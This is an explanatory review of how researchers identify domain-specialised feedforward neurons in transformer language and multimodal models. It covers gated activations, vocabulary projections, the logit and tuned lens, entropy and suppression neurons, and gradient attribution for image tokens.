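# Identifying domain-specialised feedforward neurons in transformer language and multimodal models

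## What is a feedforward neuron, and what would make it specialised to a domain?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current ones build on the transformer, a 2017 design that alternates attention layers with feedforward layers. The feedforward layers hold most of the parameters. They consist of hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the model's running state. Some neurons respond mainly to one kind of input, such as French text, program code or satellite photographs. Researchers look for these neurons partly to learn how a model organises what it has learned, and partly in the hope that training could change only the relevant neurons.

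### One token's path through the model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, trace what happens to one of them. The model looks the token up in an embedding matrix and gets a vector, typically several thousand numbers long. Each layer then adds its results to that vector:

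$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

Here $h^{l-1}$ is the token's vector before layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what attention adds to it, and $f^{l}$ is what the feedforward part adds. The vector that accumulates these additions across layers is called the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions in the text, while the feedforward part works on each position separately (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026). A neuron that responds to Spanish in general, not just to particular Spanish words, therefore depends on attention to have already brought context from other positions to the token's position.

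After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one, which are used to choose the next token.

### The feedforward layer as a sum over neurons

The original feedforward layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote it as a sum (bias terms omitted):

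$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The vector $x$ is the layer's input at one position, which in most current models is a normalised copy of the residual stream. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each term of the sum is one neuron, made up of one coordinate of the layer's hidden vector, its incoming weights $k_i$ and its output vector $v_i$. The incoming weights determine how strongly the neuron responds to $x$, and the result of the ReLU is its activation. Training fixes the output vector, so only the activation that scales it varies from token to token. Because the unembedding matrix accepts vectors of the same length, researchers can also try to read an output vector as a list of words.

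Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 text fragments that most activated each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows, and one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases". The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so a label like "the television neuron" may leave out much of what that neuron does. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

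Most current models use a different version of the layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several "gated" layers, in which each neuron computes two scores and multiplies them. The variant that caught on, SwiGLU, has this form when written neuron by neuron:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i)\, v_i \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

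The gate weights $g_i$ produce one score and the input weights $u_i$ the other. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. At equal parameter count and computation, SwiGLU lowered the model's log-perplexity (its error in predicting missing text) from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain, crediting "divine benevolence". Meta adopted SwiGLU in the forerunner of Llama 2 and Llama 3 (*LLaMA*, 2023), and *Prox* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted gated variant, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) write the gated layer, too, as a sum of output vectors, each multiplied by its activation, so the definition of a neuron still applies.

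### When is a gated neuron active?

In the ReLU form, a neuron is active when its activation is above zero, and only active neurons add their output vectors to the layer's output. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons.

Gating breaks this. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. Yet the best-known search for specialised neurons, by Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, counts a gated neuron as active whenever the Swish part alone is above zero, and ignores the other factor. Some invented numbers show what that rule can miss:

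| Gate score | Input score | Activation | Active by the gate rule? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | yes | adds a lot of the output vector |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | yes | subtracts just as much |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | yes | almost none |
| −1 | −4 | 1.08 | no | adds some of the output vector |

Testing whether the whole product is above zero is not obviously better. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both the input weights and the output vector leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of the product is partly arbitrary. The gate's sign has a fixed meaning, but a count based on it measures how often the gate opens and is a weak guide to how much the neuron contributes. One way to avoid this problem is to average the absolute value of the product, as Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) do in *Decodable But Not Detachable*.

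Papers define "neuron" differently. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) counts each column of the gate, input and output matrices as a separate neuron, so its totals are not comparable with those from papers that count hidden coordinates.

### How many neurons there are

Llama-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that appears often in this research, has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in all, so selecting even 1% of them means picking about 3,500. Its layers are gated, which makes them narrower than plain ones. A plain layer is usually four times as wide as the residual stream, which for this model would be 16,384 neurons. A gated layer needs three weight matrices instead of two, so designers cut the width by a third to keep the parameter count about the same, and then round. Tang and colleagues count roughly 492,000 neurons in BLOOM, a multilingual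 model of about the same size with plain layers, and 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2.

The largest open models use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace each feedforward block with several "experts", as Raschka explains in an online guide to model architectures. A small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them on a given token, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in ordinary "dense" models. But a neuron inside an expert could be inactive on French text because the router never sent it a French token, and the specialisation would then belong at least partly to the router. Tang and colleagues studied Llama-2 and BLOOM models, which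 are dense, so their results do not settle how routing affects specialisation.

### Where the neurons sit in a multimodal model

A multimodal model here means a language model that also receives images or sound. The common design for images has three parts, and LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, is a simple example. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of feature vectors. A projector, which in LLaVA is a single trainable matrix, converts each feature vector to the length of a word embedding. The language model then processes the converted vectors, called visual tokens, together with the words of the user's question. Newer models elaborate on this design. The model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) has a two-layer projector that merges each 2×2 block of image features into one visual token, and it also feeds features from several depths of the encoder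 into matching layers of the language model.

The encoder, projector and language model can all contain neurons. *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports 454,700 in a LLaVA-NeXT model and 665,600 in InstructBLIP. Both use Vicuna-7B as their language model, a descendant of Llama with the same number of neurons (352,256), so the encoder and projector together have about 102,000 in the LLaVA-NeXT model and 313,000 in InstructBLIP. A neuron's location affects what a finding about it means. A neuron in LLaVA's encoder can respond only to the image, but one in the language model also processes words, so an apparent "medical image" neuron there may be responding to medical vocabulary in the question.

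Some recent models depart from this layout. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, describe models that train the encoder from scratch alongside the language model, and others that omit it and feed image patches directly into the language model. They trained the alternatives on the same data with the same total computation. The encoder-free model did worse on questions about images, even after they enlarged its language model by the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters. In an encoder-free model, any neurons specialised for vision have to develop among the ones that also process text.

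### Five things "domain" can mean

Papers on specialised neurons use "domain" for at least five different ways of sorting inputs.

Language is the most familiar kind of domain. Tang and colleagues ran Wikipedia text in seven languages, including English, Chinese and Indonesian, through Llama-2 and looked for neurons that were active mostly in one or two of those languages.

Academic subject is a finer division than language, since texts on different subjects can share a language. Armstrong and colleagues sorted English exam questions into quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

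Huo and colleagues define a domain by its type of image: everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving scenes, or satellite and aerial images. They represent each domain with a single question-answering dataset, so a neuron that looks specialised to medical images could partly be responding to how the questions in that dataset are worded.

Modality is the channel through which information arrives. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) triggers the same piece of knowledge through text alone, through an image alone, and through both together, and ranks the language model's neurons by their contribution in each case. Because the content stays fixed, this contrast is cleaner than one between street photographs and lung scans.

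Finally, a domain can be a type of task. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues used 46 tasks in four groups: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. They compared near-identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, to estimate which neurons mattered to the answer. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) does something similar for legal and mathematical tasks.

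The categories overlap. Armstrong and colleagues treat program code as a domain alongside English, Spanish and Chinese, whereas Han and colleagues class code understanding as formal reasoning, along with arithmetic.

Whether a study finds specialised neurons can depend on the categories it tests. Armstrong and colleagues applied one procedure to both academic subjects and languages, counting code as a language, across 939,008 neurons in three models. For each neuron, they computed the share of its average activity that fell in each of four domains, so a neuron with no preference would score 25% for each. Depending on the model, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons gave more than 60% of their activity to a single language or to code. No neuron did so for an academic subject. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the models' internal activations more than 85% of the time,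 so information about the subject was present but spread over many neurons. They argue that specialised neurons form only where domains use largely different tokens in the training data. Chinese and code share few tokens, while biology and physics questions share most of theirs. The results fit this explanation, but all three models were already trained, and testing the cause would require training models on different mixes of data.

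### Three claims that need different evidence

"This model has French neurons" can mean any of the following:

1. Certain neurons fire more on French than on other languages.
2. The model needs those neurons for French, and much less for anything else.
3. Knowing which neurons they are helps someone train a better model.

Recording a neuron's activations on labelled text is enough to support a claim about when it fires. Detection scores, such as the one Tang and colleagues proposed, reduce those recordings to one number per neuron.

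Testing whether a model needs a neuron for a domain requires an intervention. Ablation replaces the neuron's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and measures how the output changes. A fair test also ablates an equal number of randomly chosen neurons as a control, because damaging any few thousand neurons may do some harm. A neuron can fire often on French and still fail this test if other neurons do the same work or if its output vector barely affects the prediction. Ablating a neuron can also harm a domain it isn't specialised for, because some neurons matter to every domain. Armstrong and colleagues set aside the most active 0.1% of neurons because removing them damages every domain. The legal-reasoning study likewise had to remove neurons that were influential in all seven of its tasks before it could isolate task-specific ones, and it managed this only in some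 models.

Evidence that a model needs certain neurons for a domain does not establish whether training those neurons would improve its performance there. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices whose product adjusts them. Both are already routine for multimodal models. *SVIT* (2023), for example, first trains only the projector of a LLaVA model and then tunes the language model along with it, either in full or with LoRA. Tuning selected neurons has to be compared with these methods, and with tuning an equal number of random neurons on the same data. It could easily do worse. The neurons a model relies on for French may already work well, and there may be more to gain from training neurons that contribute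 little to French so far, or the attention layers.

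## How can a neuron's effect be read as words?

A vocabulary projection multiplies a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to score and rank every token in the vocabulary. If "scan", "tumour" and "biopsy" rank highest, we may be justified in calling the neuron medical, depending on what the ranking measures.

### From a vector to a ranked list

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, derived the meaning of the ranking. Let $x$ be the residual stream at one position and $e_w$ the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $w$. If the model predicted the next token from $x$ alone, the logit of $w$ would be $e_w \cdot x$, and softmax would give $w$ a probability proportional to $\exp(e_w \cdot x)$. A neuron with activation $m$ and output vector $v$ now adds $mv$ to $x$. The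 logit becomes

$$e_w \cdot (x + mv) = e_w \cdot x + m\,(e_w \cdot v)$$

and so

$$p(w) \;\propto\; \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\times\,\exp(m\, e_w \cdot v)$$

The first factor is the token's score before the neuron's contribution, and the second is the neuron's effect. The projection $e_w \cdot v$ depends only on trained weights, so it can be computed for every token without running the model. The activation $m$ changes with the input, but for a given input it is the same for every token. As long as $m$ is positive, sorting tokens by $e_w \cdot v$ therefore ranks them by the neuron's effect on their scores, whatever the input.

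In an invented example, a vocabulary has four tokens with equal starting logits, and a neuron's projections are 2, −1, 0 and 0.

| Token | Projection | Before | After, activation 1.5 | After, activation −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scan | 2 | 25% | 90.0% | 0.8% |
| road | −1 | 25% | 1.0% | 68.6% |
| river | 0 | 25% | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| the | 0 | 25% | 4.5% | 15.3% |

With an activation of 1.5, the neuron multiplies the unnormalised probability of "scan" by $e^{3}$, or about 20, and that of "road" by $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22. It does not change the unnormalised probabilities of "river" and "the", but their final probabilities both fall from 25% to 4.5% because the four must sum to one. Adding 10 to all four projections would not change the final probabilities, because these depend only on the differences between projections. A positive projection therefore does not guarantee that a token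 becomes more likely.

The starting logits matter too. Suppose "the" had begun with a logit of 5 and the other three with 0. The same neuron would raise "scan" from 0.7% to about 12%, but "the" would remain the top prediction at 87%. The ranking shows how the neuron shifts the logits, but whether that shift changes the prediction depends on everything else in the residual stream.

The derivation leaves out the normalisation that most models apply to the residual stream just before the unembedding matrix. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still widely used in this research, subtracts the vector's average, divides by its standard deviation and rescales each coordinate by a learned weight. Dividing by a single number cannot reorder the tokens, but the other two operations can. Geva and colleagues projected all of GPT-2's output vectors with and without normalisation and compared the top 30 tokens.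 The average overlap was 64.5%, against roughly zero for a comparison with random vectors. They divided the number of shared tokens by the number that appear on at least one list, so 64.5% means that about 23 or 24 of the 30 tokens were the same. That is enough to support the same rough label, but not an exact order. The check also normalises each output vector by itself, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream, and the effects of some neurons depend on this difference, as described below.

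### Negative activations turn the list upside down

When $m$ is negative, the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list. In the last column of the table, "road" goes from 25% to 69% as a result. A ReLU neuron can't do this because its activation never drops below zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother function that dips below zero, and Geva and colleagues found negatively activated neurons among the ten largest contributors to some of its layers' outputs. In the gated layers of current models, strong activations of either sign are normal.

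Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 30 of OLMo-7B, an open language model, that predicts "when" by activating negatively. It does so if the residual stream contains time-related tokens but not yet "when". If the time-related tokens are also missing, the neuron activates positively and suppresses "when" further. Someone who read only the top of this neuron's list would miss "when", the word it is most clearly associated with.

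Other neurons promote different words depending on whether their activation is positive or negative. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes one in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Its activation is positive (+2.76 in one example) on technical text about negation and polarity, such as comparison operators in C code, where it promotes words like "negative" and "positive" along with dashes and the symbols that close a block of code. Its activation is strongly negative (−4.53 in one example) on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", where it promotes "wasn't", "didn't", "until", the Spanish "hasta" and "waiting".

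The sign of a gated neuron's activation is partly arbitrary, so the choice of which end of its token list to call the top is too. A study that looks only at the highest-ranked tokens therefore misses the lowest-ranked ones, which are equally worth reading. It is better to read both ends and record the sign of the activation on the texts of interest. In many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the largest activation of one sign was much bigger than the largest of the other, and the bigger one was often easier to interpret.

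### Do the lists mean anything?

The derivation would hold just as well if every list were gibberish. The evidence that many are not goes back to two studies.

In the key-value memories study by Geva and colleagues, annotators looked for patterns in the text fragments that most activated each neuron. In layers 1 to 9 of the 16-layer model, most patterns were superficial, and the fragments often shared a last word. Topics and other patterns of meaning were more common in layers 10 to 16. For every neuron in the model, the researchers also compared the top token of its projected output vector with the word that actually followed its most activating fragment. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose, reaching 3.5%.

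Random guessing would score 0.0004%, so 3.5% is thousands of times better than chance. Still, even in the best layer, the top token was not the word that followed the top fragment for over 96% of neurons. Neurons whose projections concentrated most on one token matched more often. Of the 100 most concentrated, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 matched the next word in at least one of their 50 most activating fragments. The match rate varied widely. A layer-15 neuron with "each" as its top token matched 68% of its fragments, including one about bees and wasps that "resemble each" other, while a layer-12 neuron with "jail" as its top token matched 4%.

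Exact agreement on one word is a strict test, since a neuron could promote a whole category of words. In the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues instead asked whether people could find a theme. They sampled ten output vectors per layer from the same 16-layer model (160 vectors) and from the 12-layer GPT-2 (120 vectors), and gave graduate students the top 30 tokens for each vector. A theme had to cover at least four tokens. The students also annotated random vectors with the same mean and spread, because people can find themes in noise.

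| Vectors projected | Top tokens that fit a theme, 16-layer model | Top tokens that fit a theme, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole feedforward layer | 39.4% | 46% |
| Whole layer, not counting stopwords and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The themes included units of measurement, relative pronouns, adverbs, and food and drink ("coffee", "tea", "burgers", "sushi"). The totals understate the gap between real and random vectors. In the 16-layer model, the only themes in the random vectors were names, which make up much of its vocabulary. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the real vectors' top tokens belonged to a theme based on meaning, against 4% for the random ones. Still, nearly two-thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no theme. The researchers think this undercounts the real themes, because annotators, who spent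 an average of 8.5 minutes per vector, had to judge rare words and word fragments without context. Even if they are right, a list that a trained annotator can't label is of little use for finding a domain.

A neuron with a recognisable theme may not have the matching effect on what the model writes, so the same paper tested this by intervention. The researchers searched a larger GPT-2 for output vectors with top tokens such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", which took them under five minutes, then picked ten and fixed those neurons' activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Doing the same with ten neurons sampled from those whose tokens an automatic toxicity filter rated harmless reduced it only to 52.7%. The themes people had identified therefore helped to predict what the neurons would do. The intervention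 also made language modelling somewhat worse, raising perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, from 21.7 to 25.3. Fixing activations at a high value shows what a neuron can do, which may differ from what it does at its normal strength.

### One neuron, one input, or the whole state

Papers apply the unembedding matrix to several different vectors, and the resulting word lists look alike on the page.

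| What is projected | Changes with the input? | What the list describes |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's output vector, $v$ | No | The neuron's direct push per unit of activation |
| Its contribution on one input, $mv$ | Yes | How hard it pushed each token that time |
| A whole hidden state, $x$ | Yes | Everything in the residual stream so far |

Projecting a neuron's contribution ranks words in the same order as projecting its output vector, or in reverse order if the activation is negative. Projecting the contribution also shows how much the neuron changes each word's logit, which makes neurons comparable. A neuron with a projection of 2 for "scan" and an activation of 0.1 raises that word's logit by 0.2. Another with a projection of 0.5 and an activation of 4 raises it by 2, even if "scan" is far from the top of its list.

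Projecting the whole state is known as the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit it to the blogger nostalgebraist, who found in 2020 that the intermediate states of GPT-2, decoded this way, move fairly steadily towards the model's final answer. In effect, the lens skips the remaining layers and asks for a prediction early. It applies the usual final normalisation and unembedding to the state after layer $l$:

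$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{l}) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{l})$$

If the logit lens shows "scan" at layer 20, that does not identify a medical neuron. Attention could have copied the word from earlier in the text, or hundreds of neurons could each have contributed a little. Individual neurons' top tokens are also an unreliable guide to the layer's combined output. In the key-value study, Geva and colleagues found that in at least 68% of cases in every layer, the top token of the combined feedforward output was not the top token of any single neuron.

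### Early layers and the tuned lens

The projection formula treats the unembedding matrix as if it came immediately after the neuron. This is nearly true for the last layer. But a neuron in layer 3 of a 32-layer model is followed by 29 more layers, and layer 3 need not represent "medical" with the same direction that the unembedding matrix maps to medical words. Geva and colleagues suggested this might explain the near-zero agreement they found in lower layers.

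Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens can perform badly for the same reason. On a sample text, it produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. The lens is also biased, systematically giving some tokens more probability than the final layer does. They measured this bias by comparing each layer's predictions, averaged over a large body of text, with the average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the difference was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By comparison, the difference between two separately trained models, Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B, was 0.0068 bits.

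Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^{l}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l\,h^{l} + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates what the skipped layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix $A_l$ translates from the coordinates that layer $l$ uses into those that the final layer uses, which includes correcting for a few coordinates that take on extreme values in some layers but not others. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ and leaves the language model frozen. The training target is the model's own final prediction, not the correct next word, so training does not reward the correction for learning facts that the model lacks. In every model family tested, the resulting predictions were much less biased than the logit lens's and closer to the model's final prediction. Removing the directions that most affected the lens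 also tended to change the model's own output disproportionately, which suggests that the lens relies on features the model itself uses.

The tuned lens corrects the reading of whole hidden states. One can extend it to a single neuron by projecting $A_l v$ instead of $v$. If normalisation is ignored, $b_l$ cancels out of the difference the neuron makes, because it is the same with or without the neuron. But $A_l$ is fitted to typical hidden states, and a neuron that fires only on one unusual kind of text might write in a direction that rarely occurs in them. The translation could therefore be poor for the specialised neurons that the search is meant to find.

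Some early layers are readable. Geva and colleagues found themes in every layer of both their models, including the lower layers of one model where agreement was near zero. Both results can hold because a theme requires only that the top tokens belong together, while agreement requires the top token to be the next word. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens. An early-layer vector could therefore yield a coherent list because it resembles input words, even if it has little to do with the prediction. Avrahamy and colleagues relied on this kind of sharing when they chose an early layer of Gemma-2 for their analysis, and kept to middle and late layers in Llama-3.1.

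They also offer a way to estimate where readable lists are likely. Treat a neuron's projections $z$ over the vocabulary as a distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and compute its excess kurtosis:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{4}\right] - 3$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and large when a few tokens have extreme projections and the rest are near the average. In OLMo-2 7B, the typical neuron's kurtosis was near zero before training, rose sharply early in training, and ended highest in layers 15 to 20 and the last few layers. Other model families show a similar pattern. Neurons with clear lists also seem to be unusual within their layer. Avrahamy and colleagues examined neurons that earlier researchers had singled out for having one clear theme. The median one had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from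 the same layers in Llama-2 7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

### Neurons that act indirectly

Some neurons matter a great deal even though projecting their output vectors onto the vocabulary picks out no particular words. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its weights were among the largest in the model, which suggested that it was important, yet its output vector had the flattest projection of any neuron. With no later layers to influence, it could only act through the final normalisation. Fixing its activation at high values made the residual stream grow, so normalisation divided everything by a larger number and all the logits moved closer together. The prediction became less confident, but the order of the tokens barely changed.

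Suppose one token has a logit of 3 and three others have 0. The first token gets 87% of the probability. If all the logits are halved, its share falls to 60%, but it still ranks first. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found such "entropy neurons" in several model families and confirmed that they work through normalisation. These neurons write mostly into directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores, so projecting them onto the vocabulary is almost useless.

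Earlier in the network, a neuron can act by changing how attention heads behave. Heads often direct nearly all their attention to the marker at the start of the text, which adds almost nothing to their output, so they have little effect. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that controls this for a head in layer 5. When they deleted the neuron's positive activations from the head's input, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. A list of words would not reveal this effect, so a similar neuron that fired mainly on French could be important for French without any French tokens in its projection.

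These cases clearly show a general limitation of projection, which captures only a neuron's direct path to the logits. Every neuron outside the last layer can also affect the prediction through later layers. Measuring the total effect requires an intervention, such as ablating the neuron and running the rest of the model.

### Neurons that suppress tokens

Geva and colleagues (2022) concluded that feedforward layers work mainly by promoting tokens. When a token became the top prediction, the neurons contributing most had strongly raised its score. When it lost that position, the effects on its score roughly cancelled out, which suggests that other tokens had overtaken it. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the leading token's score.

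Gurnee and colleagues looked at those late layers more closely, in five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points. They sorted neurons by the shape of their projections. Prediction neurons raise a coherent set of tokens and leave most others alone, as one does for numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Suppression neurons lower such a set; one of them pushes down tokens that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons split the vocabulary, for instance by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Both prediction and suppression neurons have high kurtosis, but the extreme values lie on the positive side for prediction neurons and on the negative side for suppression neurons. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, and then suppression neurons abruptly take over at the very end. The pattern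 was much the same in all five copies and in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. (GPT-2 and Pythia have plain layers. In a gated model the side on which the extremes lie means little until one also knows the sign of the activation.)

Suppression neurons can mislead a search for domain-specialised neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years, for example, is most active where a year is about to appear. The researchers think that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several neurons with opposing effects produce a better-calibrated estimate together than any one would alone. So a neuron with medical terms at the bottom of its list may well be most active in medical text. Looking only at its top tokens would miss this connection, and its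 suppression of medical terms is not evidence that it is unrelated to medicine.

### Several concepts in one list

Polysemantic neurons pose a different problem, because one output vector can promote several unrelated groups of tokens at once. The top 30 tokens may then show only the strongest group or a mixture of all of them. Avrahamy and colleagues built a method called ROTATE to separate the groups. It searches for a direction close to the neuron's weight vector whose projection has the highest possible kurtosis, records the tokens that stand out, hides them, and searches again, up to 50 times. The search uses only the weights, not text.

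A method designed to find peaks will tend to find them, so the more convincing evidence comes from removing them. The researchers removed one of these directions from a neuron's output vector and inserted the altered vector into a prompt that makes the model describe the vector's content in words. The direction's own top tokens then appeared 87% to 90% less often. Removing a different direction from the same neuron made them slightly more frequent on average. The groups of tokens therefore seem to be separable parts of the neuron's output.

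Reading further down the ordinary list doesn't recover the hidden groups. For 20 neurons in Gemma-2, 97.1% of the tokens that characterised the separated directions lay outside the top 200 of the raw projection. That figure comes from the neurons' gate weights, which help determine when a neuron fires, and the share could differ for output vectors. ROTATE can't help with entropy neurons because it finds only what lines up with the vocabulary.

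### What a neuron writes and what makes it fire

Even a perfect projection describes only the output side of a neuron. What activates the neuron depends on its input weights, which are not part of $e_w \cdot v$. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives an example of a feature (the paper's word for a neuron or another direction inside a model) that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war. Someone who saw only the projection would have classified the feature under military history. The input and output are connected by phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

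They also measured how well a projection predicts what triggers a neuron. For 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, they had a language model write a short description of each neuron from its projection, using 50 tokens from each end. Another model then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. The description passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron more on average. Descriptions based on projections passed 71.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% for those based on texts that had activated the neuron. A worthless description should pass about half the time by chance, so projections carry some information about triggers, but not a lot. Projection-based descriptions did better when the researchers amplified a feature and asked a judge to match the generated text to a description. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best.

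Projections reveal something about what triggers a neuron partly because some neurons write roughly what they detect. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of every neuron in Llama-3.2-3B, counting two vectors as related if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 or below −0.5. In a quarter of the neurons, the output vector was related to at least one of the two input vectors, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reached half. Most of these neurons strengthen a direction already present, so their projections are a fair clue to what activates them. In the last layers, more of them write the opposite of what they detect. The remaining three-quarters write in a direction at most weakly related to anything they detect.

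In the four-token example, the neuron promotes "scan". It might fire on radiology reports, on articles about network security, where attackers scan for open ports, or on instructions for a supermarket checkout. Its projection would be identical in all three cases, so finding out which domains activate it requires running labelled text from each one through the model and recording when the neuron fires.

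## What do word projections show when the input is an image?

A vocabulary projection has a clear meaning at a text position because the model is trained to predict the next token there. A visual token, one of the vectors that the encoder and projector make from an image, has no next word to predict. In the usual training recipe, described in *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), only the words of the caption count towards the loss. The unembedding matrix would still produce a ranked list of words at an image position, but the model isn't trained to make that list correct.

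A single neuron's projection is also harder to interpret when the input is an image. A neuron that is active at an image position adds its output vector to the residual stream there, but the model chooses its next word at a later position. The neuron can influence that word only through attention, which transforms the information it carries. So the formula from the previous section, in which a neuron raises a word's logit by its activation times its projection, does not apply. The projection is still informative if the model uses the same direction for "horse" in a picture as in a sentence, but that needs testing.

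### Tracing a caption back to image patches

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, tested it on a model that combined BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, with GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single linear layer connected the two, and it was trained on captioned images while GPT-J stayed frozen. GPT-J received each image as 196 visual tokens, one per patch, followed by the words "A picture of", and completed the caption.

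The researchers first tested whether the linear layer already turned image patches into words. For 1,000 images, they found the five word embeddings closest to each visual token and rated how well those words fit the image using CLIPScore, an automatic measure. The visual tokens scored 19.17, about the same as random vectors at 19.22, while object names from human annotations scored 27.89. For one patch in a picture of a snowboarder, the closest words were "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged". The researchers concluded that the translation into language must happen deeper inside GPT-J.

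To find the neurons responsible, they used attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to a given output. Their score for neuron $k$ and caption word $c$ was

$$g_{k,c} = z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_k}$$

where $z_k$ is the neuron's value at an image patch, just before the non-linear function, and $y_c$ is the word's logit. The derivative measures how fast the logit changes as $z_k$ changes, and it includes effects that travel through attention and later layers. If $z_k$ is 2 and the logit rises at a rate of 0.3 per unit, the score is 0.6. That is roughly how far the logit would fall if $z_k$ were zero, though the estimate is exact only when the relationship is a straight line. One backward pass through the network gives the scores for all neurons, which makes the method far cheaper than ablating them one by one.

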